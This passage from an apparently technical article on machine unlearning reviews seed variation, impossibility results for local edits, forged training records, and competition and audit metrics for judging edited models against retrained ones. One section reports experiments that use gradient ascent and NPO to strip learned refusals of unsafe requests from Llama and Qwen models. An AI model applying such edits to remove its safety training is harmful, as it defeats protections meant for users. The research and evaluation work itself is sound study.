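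Lanyon and colleagues also tested a search-ranking model, comparing ten models trained with different seeds and edited once each against one trained model edited ten times. Results varied substantially more across the ten training seeds. In a smaller language-model experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They used five training seeds and edited each resulting model once. All five models started from the same pretrained weights, so the training seed affected only the fine-tuning.

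For gradient ascent, the five results covered nearly the whole possible range, both for general ability and for closeness to the retrained model. With one edit per original, this experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of seed. The spread in general ability is more convincing evidence of instability than the spread in closeness. The closeness score is a p-value, and p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when two distributions match perfectly, so a wide range of them is weak evidence of instability.

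### Retrained models that look suspicious

In the earlier benchmark *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) found that an edit's results vary with the seed even when the settings and the data split stay the same. They compared 18 edits on five image datasets and two network designs, with ten training seeds for each original and retrained model. The later experiments with 75 seeds confirmed the variation and separated the part due to training from the part due to editing.

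Cadet and colleagues also checked whether a simple membership inference attack, based on the size of the model's error on each picture, wrongly flags the same pictures as training data with every seed. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 10% of the forget set in all ten retrained ResNet-18 models, although none of those models had trained on the pictures. If each flag were an independent coin toss, only 0.1% of pictures would be flagged all ten times.

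Something about those pictures, perhaps how easy they are to classify, must make the attack flag them whatever the seed. So when the attack flags a picture on an edited model, that is evidence of a leftover trace only if it flags the same picture less often on retrained models.

### Seed variation in language-model pretraining

If the forget set was part of a language model's pretraining data, a true reference model needs a new pretraining run. The pretraining seed, which fine-tuning experiments hold fixed, then adds variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation with ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was mostly stable across runs of the same size.

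Individual answers varied much more between seeds than scores did. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On questions with four equally popular options, that means giving the same answer about 62% of the time. Two models retrained on the same data can have nearly equal scores and still disagree on many questions, so a test that compares answers one by one needs a separate measure of how often such models normally disagree.

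Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training loss and unusually low accuracy. A tester who drew three of those ten runs at random as references would include at least one outlier 53% of the time. Excluding failed runs is reasonable, but the tester should set the exclusion rule in advance and apply it to original and retrained models alike.

For larger models, the spread depends heavily on the benchmark. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings of 2 to 4 points at 1.3 billion parameters, so an apparent 2-point improvement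 can be due to chance.

Measurements from 2026 show smaller spreads for scores averaged over several tasks. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters and below 0.1 at 3.3 billion. Three runs at 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores within 0.5 points of one another, but their scores on a grammar test were 1.6 points apart. Both studies used only three seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% range for a standard deviation estimated from three runs is about half the estimate to six times it, or 0.05 to 0.57 points for a measured 0.09.

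Fine-tuning can add more variation than pretraining. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) split the variance of fine-tuned language models the way Lanyon and colleagues later did for edits, and found that fine-tuning seeds contributed two to eight times as much variance as pretraining seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the spread between fine-tuning runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

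Benchmark scores may also miss the places where retrained models differ most. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to compare the probabilities that five PolyPythias runs of each size assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word). This measure is 0 for identical predictions and grows as the predictions differ more. Late in training, runs of the larger models became more similar to each other, while runs of the smallest did not. The runs agreed most on common words and grammatical words. On rare tokens, they disagreed more after training than before it. A forget set full of names and unusual facts consists largely of rare tokens, so a test on it may face more seed variation than an average over ordinary text would suggest.

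*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives rough reference values for that average. Models with 410 million parameters and different seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte of text apart, excluding the two outlier runs. The median distance between a base model and its fine-tuned version was 0.40, although those were different and often larger models. If an edited model is within 0.1 of a retrained one on general text, seed variation alone may explain the distance, but the average could still hide a clear trace of a small forget set.

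Few developers can pretrain a large model ten times to measure how much its scores vary between seeds. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, suggest using the variation in a model's score over the last checkpoints of a single run instead. They trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between seeds, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect linear relation). Checkpoint variation can help a tester choose a less noisy benchmark, but it can't replace a second training run. All the checkpoints share one set of initial weights and one data order, just as ten edits of one original share a starting model.

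## Whether an edit can reach the retrained model

A trained model's weights depend on the training data, the order of that data, and the training seed. Language models are usually trained in stages, for instance on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests. Someone who edits the model later may not know the order of these stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He, Goyal and Arora, October 2025) argues that a common kind of edit can't be relied on to reach the retrained model if the editor doesn't know that order.

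The argument concerns *local* edits, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is the simplest. Developers like local edits for large models because the computation required doesn't grow with the size of the retain set.

### The same data in a different order

Yu and colleagues study linear regression in two stages. Each stage chooses the weights θ that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

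Here X holds the stage's inputs, y the correct answers, and θ_prev the weights at the end of the previous stage. The first term is the error on the new data. The second is a *ridge* penalty of strength μ, which keeps the weights near their previous values.

A model with a single weight that starts at 0 illustrates this. Dataset A contains one example with input 1 and answer 1, and dataset B contains one with input 1 and answer 0.6. With μ set to 1, each training stage ends halfway between the previous weight and the new answer. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then 0.55. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.3 and then 0.65. If A is the forget set, the retrained model is trained only on B and ends at 0.3.

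Suppose we now apply gradient ascent on A to both models, with a step size of 0.05. Each step increases the distance between each model's weight and 1, the answer to be forgotten, by 10%, so the gap between the two models also grows by 10%.

| Steps of the edit | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
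| 50 | −51.8 | −40.1 | 11.7 |

After 50 steps the gap is about 117 times as large as at the start, and both models are useless. Earlier, one model came close to 0.30 after five steps and the other after seven. Each has a good stopping point, but a developer who doesn't know the training order can't tell which of the two to use.

With many weights, let Δ_t be the difference between the two models' weights after t steps. Then

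Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U)ᵗ Δ_0

where X_U holds the k forgotten inputs, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. The forgotten answers have dropped out, because they push both models equally. The part of Δ_0 that lies along the forgotten inputs grows at every step, and the rest stays as it was. Yu and colleagues prove that the growing part is almost never zero if the data come from continuous distributions, and that a large enough test set will reveal it. Their theorem follows. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

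C · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

for positive constants C and ρ. In the one-weight example, ρ is 0.1.

Suppose an edited model matches the retrained model if the average squared difference between their predictions is at most τ. By the triangle inequality, the average squared difference between two edited models that both match is at most 4τ. Once that difference grows past 4τ, at least one of the two does not match.

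The theorem covers gradient ascent on a squared error, whose steps get larger as the predictions get worse. It doesn't cover local edits whose steps shrink, and we can conclude little from it about the first few steps, where a sensible developer would stop. The evidence for both cases comes from experiments.

### Language models trained in four stages

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in sequence. Three of the datasets taught instruction following, facts about TOFU's fictional authors, and grade-school mathematics, always in that order. The fourth taught the model to refuse unsafe questions, and came first, second, third or last. The researchers then tried to remove the refusals from each of the 20 resulting models with three local edits: gradient ascent, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO)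 and SimNPO. NPO lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten relative to the model before the edit, in steps that shrink as those answers become unlikely. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the earlier model.

The table shows results for gradient ascent after one pass over the refusal data. The middle columns show the drop in the average log probability of a refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so larger numbers mean more forgetting. The last column shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems.

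| Base model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | GSM8K change across the four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 | −8 to +39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 | −14 to −2 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +12 to +36 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 | −55 to +2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 | −23 to +6 |

The same edit could leave mathematical ability almost intact or severely damage it, depending on when the model had learned to refuse. It removed refusals most slowly when the model had learned them last. On the largest Qwen model, one pass of an edit meant to remove recently learned refusals made them more likely.

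Yu and colleagues call the slower forgetting of recent data a *recency effect*. They report one exception among their 15 combinations of model and edit, but their results table contains two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. With gradient ascent, all five base models forgot most slowly when the refusals came last. If position made no difference, the chance of that result would be about one in a thousand.

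Some pairs of Llama models with almost identical predictions before the edit still diverged during it. So even if the later stages had already weakened the refusals, leaving the edit less to change, that can't be the whole explanation.

The order of training also affected whether forgetting spread to a paraphrase. In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned a refusal and two wordings of a compliant reply to each of 40 unsafe prompts. The researchers then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two wordings. Under four of the six possible training orders, only that wording became less likely. Its paraphrase also became less likely under the other two, in which the model had learned the removed wording first.

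Yu and colleagues didn't retrain any of these models without the data, so their experiments measure how far the edited models are from one another, not how far each is from its target. Except for a repeat with four seeds on the smallest Qwen model, the experiments also don't separate the effect of order from the seed variation described in the previous section.

### When the order is fixed and known

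The theorem shows that one local edit can't reach the retrained model for two different training histories. A developer who always trains in the same order has only one history, and the (ε, δ) definition compares distributions of models from one specified training procedure. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that this developer's edited model matches the retrained one in distribution.

Its algebra still makes such a match harder, because Δ_t can be the difference between any two models that go through the same edit, including two that differ only in their training seed. Ridge regression has a single solution, so its weights don't vary with the seed, but suppose the weights of both original and retrained models did, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A developer who always trains on A and then B could tune gradient ascent to bring the average across seeds from 0.55 to exactly 0.30. That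 edit would multiply every model's distance from 1 by 0.70/0.45, or 1.56. It would also raise the standard deviation by the same factor, to 0.031, so the edited and retrained distributions would differ despite having the same average. Consistent with this, Lanyon and colleagues found that edited classifiers typically varied more across training seeds than retrained ones.

The result of an edit can also depend on the order in which it processes the forgotten examples. Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026) found in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering* that, for gradient ascent, this order changes the balance between forgetting and retention even when the number of steps is the same.

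A newer impossibility result applies even when the training procedure is fixed, and it also covers comparisons between distributions. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) consider any edit that receives only the trained model and the forget set. For example, a learner might store the smallest positive example it has seen as its threshold. A dataset with positive examples at 3, 5 and 9 and another with positive examples at 3, 8 and 9 both give a threshold of 3. After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The edit receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it must produce the same distribution of outputs, which can't be close to both targets.

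This argument does not apply to an edit that ignores its inputs and always returns the same model. Radić and colleagues exclude such an edit by requiring that an empty deletion request leave the model nearly unchanged. If an empty request moves the model by less than a quarter of the distance between the two targets 99.9% of the time, their bound implies that ε is at least 5.5. Here ε is the upper limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, the two targets can be arbitrarily far apart after a single deletion, so no finite ε holds for every dataset.

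This result concerns guarantees that cover all datasets. A developer with one dataset and one forget set could still find an edit that happens to give the right answer, but would need retrained models to confirm it.

### Edits that know more than the forget set

Yu and colleagues say their claim doesn't cover edits that use the retain set, training designed to make later removal possible, or certified procedures with stronger assumptions about access to the data or the model. They summarise the claim as a triangle, in which an edit to a model trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: matching retraining, using only gradients on the forget set, and not requiring knowledge of the training history.

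In simple cases, more information removes the obstacle. In the one-weight example, the developer could continue training on B with the original penalty, which pulls the weight towards 0.30 from either side. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, both models are within 0.002 of 0.30 after 50 steps, whatever order they trained in. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, study a related effect in models that process deletion requests one after another. The more strongly each update shrinks existing differences, the less the final model depends on earlier requests.

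An edit can match the retrained model exactly if the developer stores the right information during training. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network. This layer can be computed from two sums over the training examples, so the developer can subtract a deleted example's contribution from both and recompute the layer. The result is the same layer that retraining would give, regardless of the order of additions and deletions. The guarantee covers only that layer, so it doesn't help if the fixed network learned from the forgotten data.

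Such records take space. Radić and colleagues calculate that a threshold learner trained on 1,000 examples from a million possible values ordinarily retains about 10 bits of information about its data. It has to retain on the order of 1,000 bits to support deleting any 100 examples without access to the rest.

An edit can use the retain set and still move the model away from the retrained one. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analyses edits that combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and shows how they can fail in a logistic-regression model. Suppose 90 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 forgotten ones have a feature that always indicates the correct label. Removing the forget set raises the feature's share of the data from 9.5% to 10%, so retraining increases its weight slightly, from 0.549 to 0.567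 with a penalty strength of 0.1. But the ascent part of the edit works against features that the forgotten examples share with the retained ones, and the weight falls towards 0.352. Every step takes it further from the retrained value, so stopping early can only limit the error.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 edited and 100 retrained classifiers. With most settings, the edits either barely changed the original model or broke it. For ten randomly chosen pictures, some runs of plain gradient ascent came close to the retrained models, but only with a suitable learning rate and stopping time. Identifying those runs requires retrained models.

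### Forged training records

Even if an edit reaches the retrained model, the final weights can't prove it, because one training batch can be swapped for another with little effect on the update. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 and call it *forging*. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² around their mean, the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, so two large batches drawn from the same source give nearly the same update, whichever examples they contain.

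Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each step to be forged, they drew random batches without the disputed image and kept the batch that produced weights closest to the recorded ones. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged weights typically differed from the recorded weights by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

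Forging can take more computation than retraining. By their formula, a developer who trained for 20 passes and tries 100 candidate batches per forged step needs 2,000 gradient computations to remove one image from the record. Retraining for 20 passes on the same 60,000 images in batches of 1,000 takes 1,200. Forging may still appeal to a dishonest developer because it leaves the model exactly as it was.

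Comparing how often each procedure produces a given result avoids part of the problem, because training on ordinary random batches without the mislabelled cat would produce a model that calls it a chair only about 1% of the time. But Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer who can choose how often each batch is drawn could reproduce the distribution of results as well. Anyone claiming a match therefore has to fix the rule for drawing batches along with the rest of the training procedure.

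### Can an auditor detect forging?

Later work disputes how easily forged records would pass an audit. An auditor can take each recorded set of weights, apply the recorded batch and check whether the result matches the next set. A step is *unforgeable* if no other batch could have produced it. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that steps are unforgeable under certain conditions, which held at every checkpoint sampled in its experiments.

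That settles the matter only if the auditor tolerates no error, which requires the original hardware and software because honest recomputation on other machines gives slightly different weights. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences and found that existing forging methods often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would detect these forgeries, so the tiny errors that Thudi and colleagues reported may not be small enough to escape detection.

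A more capable forger might construct new examples instead of searching existing ones. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may give the same gradient if pixels and labels can take any value. They conjecture that finding one made of valid images may be computationally infeasible. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, bound the volume of the region where a forging example could lie. For linear regression with ten input features, halving the tolerance cuts the bound by a factor of about 16. A random example is therefore very unlikely to work, and Dixit and colleagues argue that a statistical check could detect one built for the purpose because it would look unusual. But a deliberate search could still succeed even if the volume is small, and an exact copy of the disputed example elsewhere in the data would replace it with no error and look ordinary.

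All these checks need the training record, including the intermediate weights and the batches. An auditor who receives only the final weights can't run any of them.

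## Estimating the gap for each forgotten example

A tester who can run both the edit and the retraining can repeat each many times and compare the two groups of models, without needing a training record. The 2023 competition hosted by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, did this on a large scale. Its scoring method used the (ε, δ) definition to estimate ε for each forgotten picture.

### From two groups of models to one ε

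The tester trains N original models with different seeds, edits each of them, and trains N retrained models. Every edited and retrained model then receives the same forgotten picture, and the tester records p, the probability it gives to the correct label. Many of these probabilities are crowded close to 1, so the tester rescales them to

log(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The rescaled scores are closer to a bell curve.

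With N = 512, as in the competition, each picture has 512 scores from edited models and 512 from retrained ones. The tester looks for the rule that best separates the two groups. A one-threshold rule assigns every score above some value to whichever group has the higher median. A two-threshold rule assigns the scores between two values to the more tightly bunched group. Triantafillou and colleagues tried many rules of both kinds and kept the one that gave the largest ε, because a weak rule can fail to separate the groups even when they differ. They left out rules with three or more thresholds, which might fit chance patterns in the sample.

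A rule's error rates limit how small ε can be, as the inequalities for FPR and FNR showed. Solving those inequalities for ε gives the estimate

ε̂ = max { log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

Suppose δ is 0 and the best rule misclassifies 10% of the retrained models as edited and 20% of the edited models as retrained. The first term is log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and the second is log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08, so ε̂ is the larger, 2.08.

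If both of a rule's error rates are zero, the method sets ε̂ to infinity. If only one is zero, the method discards the rule, because the organisers attributed such cases to the limited number of models.

Treating each picture separately matters because pictures differ in difficulty. Retrained models may all be nearly certain about an ordinary picture of a cat but disagree about a blurred one. If the tester pooled the scores for both pictures, the difference between the pictures could hide a shift in either one's scores.

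### From ε to a score

The competition needed one number per entry, so the organisers sorted the pictures into bins of width 0.5 by their ε̂. A picture in bin n earns 2/2ⁿ points. Read literally, the formula that Triantafillou and colleagues give for n starts at 0, which would double every score. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), the organisers' original description of the metric, starts at 1 and lists the points:

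| ε̂ | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The picture with ε̂ = 2.08 therefore earns 0.0625 points. The average points over the forget set is the *forgetting quality*, F. The final score multiplies F by the ratio of the edited models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on test pictures. This penalizes edits that damage the model, but it raises the score when the edited models are more accurate than the retrained ones, even though that is also a mismatch.

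Averaging can hide pictures that an edit failed to forget. If every picture has an ε̂ of 0.7, F is 0.5. F is also about 0.5 if half the pictures have an ε̂ of 0.3 and, for the other half, a simple rule separates edited from retrained models almost perfectly. The second edit would leave half the people who asked for deletion exposed. The organisers considered using the largest ε̂ in the forget set instead, but feared that many edits would then look equally bad.

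### How many models it takes

The number of models limits how large a finite ε̂ can be. With N models, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/N, so with δ = 0 the largest finite estimate is log(N − 1). For 512 models that is 6.24, so the organisers used 13 bins and stopped at 6.5.

The true error rates may be higher than the observed ones, so ε may be smaller than the estimate of 6.24. To get a lower bound on ε, a tester must replace each observed rate with an upper confidence limit. For a rule that made no errors on N models, the one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). With 512 models, the limit is 0.58% and the bound on ε is log(0.9942/0.0058), or about 5.1. With 20 models, the limit is 13.9% and the bound falls to about 1.8.

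| Models per group | Largest finite estimate | Largest ε certified, with no errors seen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 512 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

These figures are slightly too high. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with only about 90% confidence. Using 97.5% limits instead lowers the bound to 4.9 for 512 models and 1.6 for 20.

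Sarmasarkar and colleagues had the same problem with a two-group test they used as a baseline. With ten runs, even perfect separation gave a lower bound of zero. If the ten were split five and five, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for each error rate would be 52%, about the error rate of random guessing.

To save computing, the competition used the observed error rates without confidence limits. That can be acceptable for ranking entries that are all subject to the same noise, but it isn't enough to support a lower bound on a particular edit's ε.

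### Choosing the rule on the scores it is tested on

Picking the best of many thresholds also raises ε̂, because some threshold will usually separate the groups by luck. Suppose an edit is perfect, so that all 1,024 scores come from one distribution, and the edited models happen to have the slightly higher median. Each of the three highest scores is about equally likely to come from either group, so the chance that at most one comes from a retrained model is about 1/2. In that case, some threshold has one retrained model and at least two edited ones above it, which makes ε̂ at least log 2, or 0.69.

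The same can happen among the lowest scores. If the search can place a threshold anywhere, about three in four perfectly matched pictures would lose at least half their point. Training more models doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the few most extreme scores, however many scores there are. A tester can measure the bias by scoring a second batch of retrained models as if they were edited models.

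The remedy is to choose the rule on one set of models and measure its error rates on another. Triantafillou and colleagues tried this with 1,024 models per group for each step. F rose, as expected, but they judged the effect not to be severe, and the ranking of the edits stayed the same. They also smoothed the distributions used for scoring to avoid error rates of exactly zero, and this may have caused part of the rise. The bias probably matters most for very good edits, whose true ε is small compared with the ε that chance alone can produce.

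### One original model or many

To save computing, the competition's organisers departed from the procedure and ran each entry 512 times on a single original model. Triantafillou and colleagues later compared this with schemes that use more computing. The table shows what each scheme requires to estimate F twenty times with 1,024 models per group.

| Scheme | Original models trained | Retrained models | What changes between estimates |
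|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | Everything |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | The edits |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | The edits |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | Which models the tester draws from the pool |

Bootstrapping means drawing models at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. A pool of 8,192 models approximated the full scheme fairly well with 40% of the training. Smaller pools did worse, and drawing more samples from the same pool did not help.

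Reuse-N-1, the scheme used in the competition, underrated an entry called Fanchuan. Fanchuan first pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all classes. It then alternates between making the model represent forgotten and retained pictures differently and training on the retain set. It adds no noise, so its results from one original model vary little. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that edits of a single original model therefore failed to cover the range of the retrained models.

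Suppose the retrained models' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and nearly all edited versions of one original model score within a band 0.1 wide at the centre of that curve. Only about 4% of retrained models score in that band, so a two-threshold rule gives an ε̂ of about log(1/0.04), or 3.2. Yet the same edit applied to many original models might reproduce the whole curve. Varying the editing seed but not the training seed can therefore make a good edit look bad.

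Apart from this, the schemes gave similar values of F and the same ranking, so Reuse-N-N is a reasonable substitute for the full scheme when a tester only wants to compare edits. It is less suitable for judging how uncertain F is, because all twenty estimates share the same original and retrained models.

### What the competition found

Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven leading entries with five published methods, and several of the entries beat the published methods on both F and the final score. The entrants had an advantage because they developed their edits against this metric, although they did not know the readout or the decision rules. To compensate, Triantafillou and colleagues chose the settings of the published methods by their final score.

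The entry with the highest F, called Sebastian, resets the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and then trains on the retain set. Its score also fell the most after the adjustment for accuracy. Resetting nearly the whole network makes the edit close to retraining, so a good score for forgetting is unsurprising, but the short training afterwards didn't fully restore the model's accuracy.

The estimates for individual pictures reveal differences that can't be seen from F. Some pictures had an ε̂ near the maximum under almost all twelve methods. Others were hard for one method and easy for another, and the hardest pictures differed between the two methods with the highest F. Unlike other leading entries, an entry called Forget left very few pictures with an ε̂ above 4, so it might be the better choice where the worst case matters.

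Researchers often use a much simpler measure, the *accuracy gap*. It is the absolute difference between the edited and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. Further training on the retain set, with its gap of 8 points (93.6% against 85.6%), also had the lowest F of all the methods. (The paper calls its gap the "lowest" too, which must be a slip, because a small gap is good and the paper describes this one as poor.)

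For other edits, the two measures often disagreed, with several edits having similar accuracy gaps but very different values of F. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label has the highest probability, so it doesn't change when confidence in that label rises from 0.6 to 0.99. Averaging also lets errors cancel. If an edited model fails on one picture that retrained models recognise but recognises another that they don't, the accuracy gap is zero even though the model differs from them on both pictures.

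### KLoM

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, replaced the search for a decision rule with a direct comparison of histograms. Their measure, *KLoM*, is short for KL divergence of margins. A margin is a score for how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For each picture, the tester sorts the margins of 100 retrained and 100 edited models into 20 bins and computes

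KLoM = Σ P(b) · log[P(b) / Q(b)]

where P(b) is the share of retrained models in bin b and Q(b) the share of edited ones. Zero means that the two histograms are identical. If a bin is empty in only one histogram, the tester sets its share there to 0.00001, which keeps the result below about 12.

KLoM needs no thresholds. Georgiev and colleagues apply it to forgotten, retained and unseen pictures. They report each group's 95th percentile, which is less likely than an average to hide a few badly matched pictures. They also compute KLoM for fully retrained models, which shows how far from zero it is when the match is perfect.

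KLoM has a weakness in that it treats the two groups differently. Suppose the histograms agree except that 5% of edited models still give the mislabelled cat a margin that no retrained model reaches. KLoM is then only about 0.05, but it is about 0.38 if 5% of retrained models instead reach a margin that no edited model does. The first case is the leftover trace that a deletion request is meant to remove. With 512 models per group, the competition's method would detect it, since a threshold that lets through one retrained model would also let through at least 26 edited ones, giving an ε̂ of 3.3 or more.

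KLoM also becomes noisy with few models. A bin with one retrained model and no edited models adds 0.07 to the sum with 100 models per group and 0.92 with ten. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used ten models and ten bins to compare training methods. At that group size, small differences in KLoM may be due to the choice of seeds.

Georgiev and colleagues compared groups of 100 models and found that earlier gradient-based edits often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. They attribute this to what they call the *missing targets* problem. Gradient ascent should stop when the model's error on a forgotten picture reaches the value it would have after retraining, but the developer doesn't know that value, and different pictures reach theirs at different times. When they instead edited the model to imitate a retrained model's outputs, the result came close to retraining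 in under 5% of the time retraining takes.

A developer who had those outputs would not need the edit, so Georgiev and colleagues predict them from models trained on random subsets of the data. Fine-tuning towards the predictions worked nearly as well as using the real outputs. Their main results use 20,000 such models, each trained on half the data, although 1,000 were enough for an effective edit. They leave the training of these models out of the comparison because a developer does it once and can reuse the models for later requests.

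Choosing an edit's settings by its KLoM creates another bias. Georgiev and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each earlier method and forget set, and reported the best result. This doesn't undermine their conclusion, because it favours the methods they were trying to beat. But Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, who used KLoM in 2025, warn that with a small forget set and a large enough grid, even plain gradient ascent can seem to work. A developer should fix the rule for choosing settings before looking at the final measure.

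### Many guesses from each model

In the competition's method, each model yields only one right or wrong answer per picture, so certifying a large ε takes many models. The 2026 audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead collects thousands of answers per edited model. In each run, they train a model on the retain set and half of 4,500 candidate pictures from CIFAR-100, then apply the edit to remove that half. The other half is never used in training. An auditor who sees only the edited model labels 1,500 candidates as forgotten and 1,500 as never seen, and skips the rest.

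A version with six batches of pictures shows how correct guesses lead to a bound. There are 20 ways to select three batches out of six, so a guess at random is right 5% of the time. If the edit satisfies the definition with δ = 0, every edited model's distribution is within a factor e^ε of the same retrained one. The distributions for any two selections are then within e^(2ε) of each other, and the auditor can name the right selection with a probability of at most

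e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

An auditor who is right half the time would show that ε is at least 1.47, before any allowance for sampling error.

With 4,500 candidates, many more selections are possible, so the bound can be much higher. After 50 runs to calibrate the guesses, ten more gave a lower bound of 81.5 for further training on the retain set. Another edit has a formal guarantee for simpler models, whose errors form a single bowl. It had a lower bound of 142.5 on a neural network, which doesn't meet that condition.

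These figures are not comparable with the competition's ε̂ for single pictures because they describe all 2,250 forgotten pictures together. Small traces of about 0.04 per picture could add up to 81.5. The figures also apply only to δ = 0. With this many guesses, even a δ of one in ten billion would make the bound useless.

The audit can also miss much of the gap. For one method with a formal guarantee, the audit's lower bound on ε was near zero even when the method's settings guaranteed only an ε of 100,000. In a simple convex problem, where the audit should work best, two versions of the test gave bounds of 1.2 and 2.5 for a method with a guaranteed ε of 10. Pessimistic guarantees may explain some of the difference, but a weak auditor could also produce a low bound.

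### When the evaluation costs more than retraining

An editing method saves computing overall only if developers use it enough times for the savings to exceed the computing used to test it. Suppose each edit takes a fifth as long as retraining, the most the competition allowed. Each edit then saves 0.8 of a training run.

| Evaluation | Cost, in training runs | Deletions needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
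| Competition, one original and 512 retrained models | 615 | 770 |
| The same with 512 originals | 1,126 | 1,410 |
| KLoM, 100 models per group | 220 | 275 |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit, 60 runs | 72 | 90 |

The calculation counts only one evaluation, with no search for good settings, and assumes that the evaluation's result holds for every later request. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Triantafillou and colleagues applied the leading entries to a second dataset, of handwritten characters, cut to the same size as the first. Some entries still beat the published methods, but none of the settings tried for Fanchuan worked well. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set, and got a lower bound of 79.5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on text by Shakespeare.

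Even within one dataset, an edit that works on one forget set may fail on another. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that no gradient ascent run showed any sign of forgetting the most influential pictures they tested. For another set of related pictures, some runs that combined ascent with training on the retain set improved. These runs took about a quarter as long as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

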